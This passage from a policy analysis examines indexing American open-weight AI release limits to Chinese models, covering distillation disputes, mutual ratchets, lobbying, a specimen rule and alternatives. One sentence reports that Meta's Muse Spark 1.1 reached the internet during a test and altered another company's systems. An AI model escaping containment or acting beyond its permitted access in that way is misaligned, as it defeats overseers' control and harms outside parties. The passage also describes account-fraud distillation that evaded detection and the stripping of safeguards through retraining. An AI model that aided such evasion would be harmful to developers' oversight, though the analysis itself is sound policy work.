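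Independent tests would not help if the rival published a model with strong general skills and kept a more dangerous version for selected users. Moonshot did something similar when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. If the index measured general ability, the published model's full score would count toward the American limit, and an American company could then publish a model with its hacking skills intact. Chinese security agencies could use that model alongside any unrestricted Chinese version. Of all the ways to move the limit, this one probably gives Beijing the most benefit for the least effort.

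It also requires no bad faith, since Moonshot's stated aim was to limit misuse. China's draft export controls could make such releases more common. 谢 and 黄 report that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the Chinese scholar Huang Li to go further by barring developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. If Beijing adopted this proposal, a general index would increasingly overstate the dangerous skills available from China. Setting a separate limit for each danger would remove most of the problem.

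### Distillation

A limit tied only to Chinese models may still depend on American ones through distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar answers. In the original form of the technique, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. Asked for the next word after "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent, and the student would learn all three figures. Hosted services don't reveal enough for this, as Interconnects explains, so outsiders have to train on the answers alone. If the weights are published, outsiders can compute all the probabilities, so an open model is a more informative teacher than an equally capable hosted one.

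Suppose Chinese developers could score 68 on their own but reach 74 by training on the answers of a model hosted by an American company. When they publish the resulting model, the American limit rises to 74. Officials would treat the Chinese model as independent foreign supply, although six of its points came from the American company. When that company improves its hosted model, the next Chinese model may improve too and raise the limit again.

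American developers also learn from Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's open release made this legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' answers this way. Abilities can therefore pass from a closed American model to an open Chinese one and then to another American developer.

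The more Chinese developers gain from distillation, the more circular this makes the index, but how much they gain is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

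Anthropic concluded that rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It has good evidence of who sent the requests, but counting exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

Interconnects estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion or so that the developers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used at a comparable stage of training. But Interconnects considered DeepSeek's share negligible and doubted that distillation was crucial for any of the three. A model sometimes gets worse when trained on another model's answers. The best models also now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

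The dispute grew after Kimi K3 appeared. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He said Moonshot had used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that the government could impose sanctions over such theft, Quartz (2026) reported.

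China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The head of Arena, which runs a popular AI leaderboard, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. But a high score is weak evidence against that idea, because a distilled model could also score well.

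Both sides could be partly right. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers catch up faster on particular skills, such as coding, but probably doesn't account for most of what their models can do. If it saved them three months, it would raise an American limit by 3.5 points, at the usual rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

How a Chinese developer trained a model matters to the government because it can influence American companies, but it makes no difference to someone planning an attack. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil. Under an index, the American limit would then rise more slowly too. Better policing of fraudulent accounts could also slow its rise, so an American company that wanted to publish stronger weights would have a reason to police its own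 accounts less carefully.

### When two countries index to each other

If China also tied its limit to American releases, each country's limit would depend on what the other had published. Suppose countries A and B have each published a model at 70. A's best private model is at 90 and B's is at 80. They take turns, and each publishes the strongest model its rule allows. The table shows the highest published level after each turn.

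| Turn | Country | No tolerance | 2-point tolerance | 2-point tolerance, but B stops after turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | B | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | A | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| 4 | B | 70 | 78 | 76 |
| 5 | A | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| 6 | B | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| 7 | A | 70 | 82 | 76 |
| 8 | B | 70 | 82 | 76 |

With no tolerance, neither country may go first, so both stay at 70 however good their private models become. If each may exceed the other's last release by 2 points, the published level rises until it reaches 82, which is B's best model plus the tolerance. If B learns enough from each of A's releases to build a model 2 points stronger, the level keeps rising until A has published its best model too. In the last column, B refuses to publish, so A can go no higher than 76.

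Testing errors can ratchet the limit upward even without a tolerance. Suppose each test is equally likely to overrate or underrate the other country's best published model by 3 points. Underrating it delays the next release, but overrating it lets a country publish a model 3 points stronger, and nobody can withdraw published weights. If both countries have stronger models ready and publish whenever they can, the limit rises by an average of 1.5 points per turn, or 15 points in ten turns.

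China has not proposed such an index. But its commerce ministry has told reporters it will remove technologies from its control list once they are no longer advanced, so foreign progress could loosen Chinese limits too. For now, the near-automatic licences in its draft would barely restrain open releases. An American index would therefore work mostly in one direction, with the American level rising when Chinese companies published and staying the same when they didn't.

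### Will China's best models remain downloadable?

In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. In July, Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access and tougher penalties for AI technology theft, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) noted that the options went as far as barring public release.

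Chinese legal scholars had proposed rules that could move the limit by restricting what Chinese developers publish. At a meeting convened by China's highest court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open technology would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers could not normally publish core technology that affects national security. Cheung and Wang saw support growing for this approach.

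A senior engineer at Z.ai said openness had seemed tolerable until then because few people have the computers to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the computers, but it also already has stronger models. That reasoning will weaken if computing becomes cheaper or Chinese models take the lead.

Two weeks after Fedasiuk's article, however, Beijing's draft controls exempted existing open models and promised easy licences for new ones. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was keeping the supply open while making clear that it could shut it off. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had taken a similar view in August. He pointed out that President Xi Jinping had called for openness as well as security and control in the same speech, and thought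 Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

Events so far fit Thorbecke's view better. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared. But the licence requirement had not yet taken effect, and the release is weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous. Fedasiuk could still be right about the strongest models, some of which Chinese companies already keep closed for commercial reasons.

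If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, an American ceiling would stay at the last published level rather than fall, because people could still download the old weights. If the best American model were 8 points above that level on Epoch's index when publication stopped, the gap would be about 22 points after a year and 36 after two. Under a safe harbour, more and more American models would need review.

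A frozen limit fits the marginal-risk argument, since a stronger American release would now give attackers something new. But many supporters of an index want American open models to compete abroad, and the limit would hold those models back just as their main competitors withdrew. Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that the United States should instead spread its technology as widely as possible while China restricts its own.

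Officials might not notice for some time that the series had ended. Moonshot went six months between publishing Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, so a long gap between one company's releases doesn't necessarily mean it has stopped publishing. Chinese developers could also keep their best models private while publishing useful but weaker ones, and the index would keep rising slowly.

### American companies and the choice of evidence

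An American company that wants a higher limit could also cite evidence selectively. A company with a model as strong as Claude Fable 5 could cite the 12 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks on which Kimi K3 won and leave out the rest. A subtler method is to test the Chinese model repeatedly and submit only the highest score. Suppose the model's true score is 70 and each test has a margin of error of 5 points at 95 per cent confidence. The highest of five independent tests would overstate the true score by about 3 points on average, even if every test were conducted honestly.

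An American company could also work with a foreign partner to raise the limit under an AI index, much as American encryption companies once had software written abroad to avoid export limits. It could publish a model that scores 70, then help a Chinese company train it further and publish the result at 74. The American company could then publish at 74 and start again. A rule that counted any model from a company based in China would allow this. A model's origin can be unclear even when no one is trying to move the limit. Lawfare notes that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and officials could classify the city's model as Brazilian or Chinese.

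CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights gave countries facing tighter restrictions a reason to favour open models.

American companies would also lobby over which models count. A developer of closed models would benefit from a low limit on its open competitors, and could argue that officials should exclude any Chinese model built through distillation. If the limit is supposed to reflect marginal risk, a developer of open models would have the stronger reply, because the supply of published weights can't be cut off, unlike the supply of machines that Toshiba sold illegally.

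Some of this lobbying may have begun. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, said that the heads of American AI companies would hardly lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Krikorian is not a neutral observer, since Mozilla supports open-source software. Companies' positions are also mixed, as OpenAI signed the July letter opposing premature restrictions.

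Lobbying over chip rules would also affect the index, because slower Chinese progress would hold down the American limit. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strictly enforcing this and other controls, and reversing some chip export licences, would raise America's computing power in 2027 from six times China's to twelve times. Nvidia sells chips and publishes open models, so looser chip rules could both increase its sales and raise the limit on the models it can release.

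Rhodium also describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the Bureau. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The reports don't prove that the contact caused the pause, and after they appeared, the department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November. But the Bureau ran the old foreign availability assessments, and if it also ran an index, companies would have a strong reason to contact it whenever a new Chinese model appeared.

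## How could an indexed rule be written, and what are the alternatives?

No bill known to be before Congress in late 2026 contains an index. The closest American text is still Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it covered closed models and judged them by the computation used to train them. Anyone drafting an index for open releases would have to work out most of the details from scratch, and every option has drawbacks.

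### Choices in drafting

A limit on a single overall score is simple, but it lets through a model that is ordinary at most things and very good at hacking. A separate limit for each dangerous skill would catch that model, but it would require more tests and produce more mistakes. If each of four independent tests wrongly fails a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, the model has a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of failing at least one. Officials would also have to create a proper biology test first.

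A fixed cap is an upper limit that no rival release can lift. Tse and colleagues favour a similar rule, under which developers would suspend any open release that crosses a "red line" for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because an open model's developer can't screen users. But an American cap binds only American companies. Once a Chinese model has passed it, the cap makes those companies lose business while doing very little to hinder attackers.

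The limit could also sit a few points below the reference model's score, to allow for errors in testing. In the earlier example, the difference between two scores had a margin of error of 6.4 points. If the American model scored the same as the Chinese one, there would be an even chance that it was actually stronger. If it scored 5 points lower, the chance would be about 6 per cent. But a 5-point margin would set American releases back by more than four months of progress on Epoch AI's index.

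Requiring a minimum time in public has a smaller downside. If a Chinese model counted toward the limit only after its weights had been online for 45 days, testers could correct an inflated score before it changed the limit, and outsiders could start to find out what the model can do after further training. The wait would lower the limit by less than 2 points on Epoch's index, though Chinese companies would have part of the market to themselves for those weeks.

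The Commerce Department's testing office has the experience to measure the models. But its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can issue only voluntary guidelines, as Just Security points out. A binding index would need other legal authority, and probably another office to make the decisions. Separating testing from decision-making would make it harder for a company or a cabinet secretary to pressure the testers. It would also allow the kind of dispute between departments that delayed the old foreign availability cases.

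If officials publish their evidence, companies can challenge it and outsiders can catch errors. However, detailed results might show attackers which model to download for a given task, and published test questions would end up in the next model's training data. Officials could publish scores, methods and reasons while keeping the questions secret. Biology may need more secrecy, since even a description of the test could reveal too much.

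The old export law made officials negotiate with a supplier's government while the President kept a control in place. An AI version could require Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing before raising the limit. Talks can't remove weights that people have already downloaded, but they might prevent the next release. Without a deadline, though, Beijing could keep American companies under the lower limit by prolonging the talks.

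An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the rule, much as time limits made officials reconsider their conditions on satellites. Drafters would have to specify whether the whole rule expires or only the safe harbour. If only the safe harbour lapsed, every model would need a review. A lapse of the whole rule would remove the review requirement, and even a one-day gap would let a company publish weights that could not be recalled.

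### A specimen rule

The nine clauses below settle these points in one possible way. All scores are out of 100, and the numbers are invented.

1. A developer may publish a model's weights without review if the model scores at or below the current limits for both hacking and biology.
2. Each limit is 5 points below the best score of any qualifying Chinese model, or equal to a fixed cap if the cap is lower. The caps are 75 for hacking and 60 for biology.
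3. A Chinese model qualifies once the public has been able to download its weights for 45 days and the testing office has tested it. Developers' own scores don't count.
4. The testing office tests every model without its safeguards, and again after retraining it for harmful use. The higher score counts.
5. If a model is above a limit but not above a cap, the Commerce Department has 60 days to decide on its release, and must approve it if it would add no material risk. If the department misses the deadline, the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
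6. No American developer may publish a model that scores above a cap.
7. The testing office publishes its scores, methods and reasons within 14 days, but may keep its questions secret.
8. When a Chinese model passes a cap, the State Department must propose talks with Beijing on future releases. The limits stay in force during the talks.
9. The whole rule expires after two years unless Congress renews it.

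Up to the indexed limits, this rule is a safe harbour. At the caps it becomes an absolute threshold.

Suppose three American companies want to publish models called Alder, Birch and Cedar. When the first two apply, the best Chinese model scores 70 overall, 65 in hacking and 50 in biology. By the time Cedar's developer applies, a newer Chinese model has reached 84 overall, 88 in hacking and 55 in biology.

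| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 62 | 64 | 78 |
| Hacking score | 55 | 72 | 80 |
| Hacking limit | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Biology score | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Biology limit | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Result | May publish | Needs a review | May not publish |

Alder is weaker than the Chinese model in every area, so its developer may publish it as soon as the testing office confirms the scores. Even this easy case takes some time, because the developer can't use the safe harbour until the government finishes its tests.

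Birch is also weaker than the Chinese model overall. A rule based on overall scores, with the same 5-point margin, would have set the limit at 65 and allowed Birch's release, raising the best hacking score among publicly available models from 65 to 72. The specimen rule sends Birch to review. Its developer can argue that the extra 7 points add no material risk, wait for a Chinese model to score 77 on hacking, or try to remove the hacking skill, which would help only if testers could not restore it by retraining the model.

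Cedar is the hardest case. Without a cap, the hacking limit would be 83 and Cedar would pass. The cap forbids its release, although anyone can download a Chinese model that scores 8 points higher. The ban protects people only if Cedar would be easier to run or more widely used, or if American websites and cloud companies stopped hosting the Chinese model. Otherwise, its main effect is to leave the market to the Chinese developer. A drafter who dislikes this result could send such models to review instead of forbidding them, but then a Chinese release would have partly lifted the cap.

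### Absolute thresholds and fixed delays

The same models fare quite differently under the main alternatives. The table assumes that any fixed thresholds equal the specimen rule's caps and that each developer already sells hosted access to its model.

| Approach | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute thresholds | May publish | May publish | May not publish |
| Release nine months after the closed version | May publish after the wait | May publish after the wait | May publish after the wait |
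| Case-by-case judgement | Probably may publish | Uncertain | May publish if it is no easier to misuse than the Chinese model |
| Manhattan Institute's plan | Scheduled release if it passes an evaluation | Scheduled release if it passes an evaluation | Scheduled release if it passes an evaluation |
| Testing of all capable models | May be too weak to need a test | Depends on the pass mark | Depends on the pass mark |
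| Limits agreed with China | May publish | May publish | May not publish, and nor may a Chinese developer with a new model as strong |

Under absolute thresholds, Birch's developer could publish without waiting for a Chinese company to catch up, because 72 is below the hacking cap.

Opponents of absolute thresholds consider them arbitrary. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticises laws and proposals that exempt models made cheaply or with little computation, arguing that these create a "regulatory cliff" beyond which open developers face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, expects any threshold for government review to rise far more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed-model companies lobby more effectively.

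The framework by Tse and colleagues offers a partial answer by basing thresholds on the danger and on how well society could withstand an attack, instead of on computation. As software companies fix flaws and DNA suppliers screen their orders, a capability that was once unacceptable could become tolerable. The limit could then rise because defences had improved, regardless of what a rival had published.

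Another common complaint is that a ban can't stop criminals from downloading Chinese weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people usually need a platform such as Hugging Face, or a cloud service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could reach. A banned model would still circulate underground, but few ordinary users would look for it there. MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach foreign data centres, where a serious attacker would probably go.

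A fixed delay, like the earlier calendar rule, would be the easiest to administer, but it would allow Cedar's release on schedule regardless of the model's capabilities. The rule would also need a different starting date for a developer that never offered a hosted version. AI Frontiers objects to any enforced gap between closed and open models because the gap would leave businesses renting capable AI from a handful of companies. The open letter Microsoft published adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

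Supporters of a delay want to give defenders a head start. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the related argument that if closed models stay about six months ahead and their developers can keep them under control, there will be time to warn people about a dangerous open model and prepare for it. He would not spend political capital on banning open models in advance.

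Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out what a head start requires. Selected defenders must finish putting their protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public gets the weights. Commey treats the timing of both events as random. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which well-resourced attackers find substitutes (both per year), and τ the delay in years. The chance that the head start works is then:

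μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline value for λ is 0.95, which means attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders take six months on average, μ is 2, and a nine-month delay works 60 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a three-month delay. Even an endless delay would work only 68 per cent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute before defenders finish.

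Those rates are assumptions, and Chinese developers may be much faster. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model on 3 December matched a closed American model released 93 days earlier. A nine-month delay would have kept the American weights private for about six more months, even though the public could already download a Chinese equivalent.

### Case-by-case judgement

Thinking Machines made a case-by-case judgement before publishing its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by the company's staff and four outside organisations, as well as tests on versions retrained to comply with harmful requests. The results were in line with those of existing open models. The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to exploit, for example because users can customise it or because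 it handles images and sound. An index based on scores would not have included that step.

Reviewers who worked this way would probably approve Alder. They might approve Cedar too, unless it ran on much cheaper computers than the Chinese model. For Birch, they would have to decide who could use its extra hacking skill, and Commey's model offers a rough guide. At the baseline rates, a well-resourced attacker without access to the AI has a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, while an ordinary defender without access has a 50 per cent chance. By the end of the year, release would therefore have helped a larger share of the defenders than of these attackers. But it would also have helped nearly all the opportunists, who have hardly any other way to get such an AI.

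The evidence for such judgements is often missing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four standards the paper proposes for evaluating open models, and most met none. Özcan and colleagues add that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

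Government reviewers can also make decisions that companies cannot predict. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.5 would not have counted under an index tied to Chinese open models, because it is American and closed. A reviewer could at least have considered the comparison, along with the fact that a closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open one.

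Supporters of case-by-case judgement can point out that no formula handles all of this. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to open release with hardly any safeguards, and each came out best under some assumptions. That is a good argument for judging each release on its facts, but it also means two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions about Birch.

### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

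AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The Institute believes developers choose Chinese models largely because American open releases are one-offs that they can't plan around. Regular releases would also let many firms host the same American model, and competition among them would push its price towards the cost of computing.

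Alder, Birch and Cedar could all be released under this plan, depending on how strict the evaluators were. The schedule would apply only to companies that wanted the antitrust protection. They might try to meet it with weak models, so the law would need to define "capable". An index might be useful here as a minimum, requiring each scheduled model to be about as good as the best Chinese one at ordinary work.

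Critics doubt that the companies deserve the reward, or need it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published two weeks before the plan, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety. If so, perhaps few companies would accept a release schedule in return for a little more antitrust protection.

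Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue for protection in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supporting a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter companies from legitimate cooperation on security. The disagreement is partly about certainty, since a company with a good legal argument may still prefer not to test it in court. The number of open models produced under the Manhattan Institute's plan would depend on how much companies value that certainty.

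### Testing every capable model

In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Testing alone doesn't limit releases, so the government would still have to set a pass mark, which could be an absolute threshold or an index. The specimen rule requires much the same tests as Anthropic's proposal, so the proposal is an alternative to the index only if its pass mark doesn't depend on what rivals have published.

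Many people distrust the proposal because of who is making it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain when officials scrutinise open ones. Critics, including David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) observes that Anthropic has never released an open model and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

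Anthropic replies that it has never asked for a ban on open models and that tests should settle whether they are riskier. It also disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, it worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years. Whatever Anthropic's motives, this is a serious reason to set the biology limit separately.

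The idea also has support from people with no closed model to protect. MacCarthy points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less strictly because its weights will be public. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes most limits on open models, would accept outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary.

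Such tests might mean little for open models, because users can strip out the safeguards after a review. Tech Brew suggests that this may be why the White House left open models out of its August framework. Testing is still worthwhile if the safeguards are removed first, as Thinking Machines did.

### Limits agreed with China

Anthropic acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Lambert, who opposes an American ban on open models, also thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on them. If both countries had agreed to the specimen rule's caps early enough, neither Cedar nor the stronger Chinese model would be available. An agreement signed after the Chinese release would stop only later models.

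China may have little reason to sign. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage. MacCarthy suggests getting leverage by making American safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, but thinks the government has given up that leverage by exempting open models. Anthropic is hopeful about at least a narrow agreement on biological weapons, because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too.

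A deal on publishing weights would be easier for China to accept than one on development, because equal caps on publishing would not stop it from overtaking the United States in private. It would also be easier to check, since anyone can see when a company posts its weights, while inspectors might never find a secret training run. However, Chinese companies depend more on open release than the leading American ones do, so identical caps would hurt them more, and Beijing would probably want something in return.
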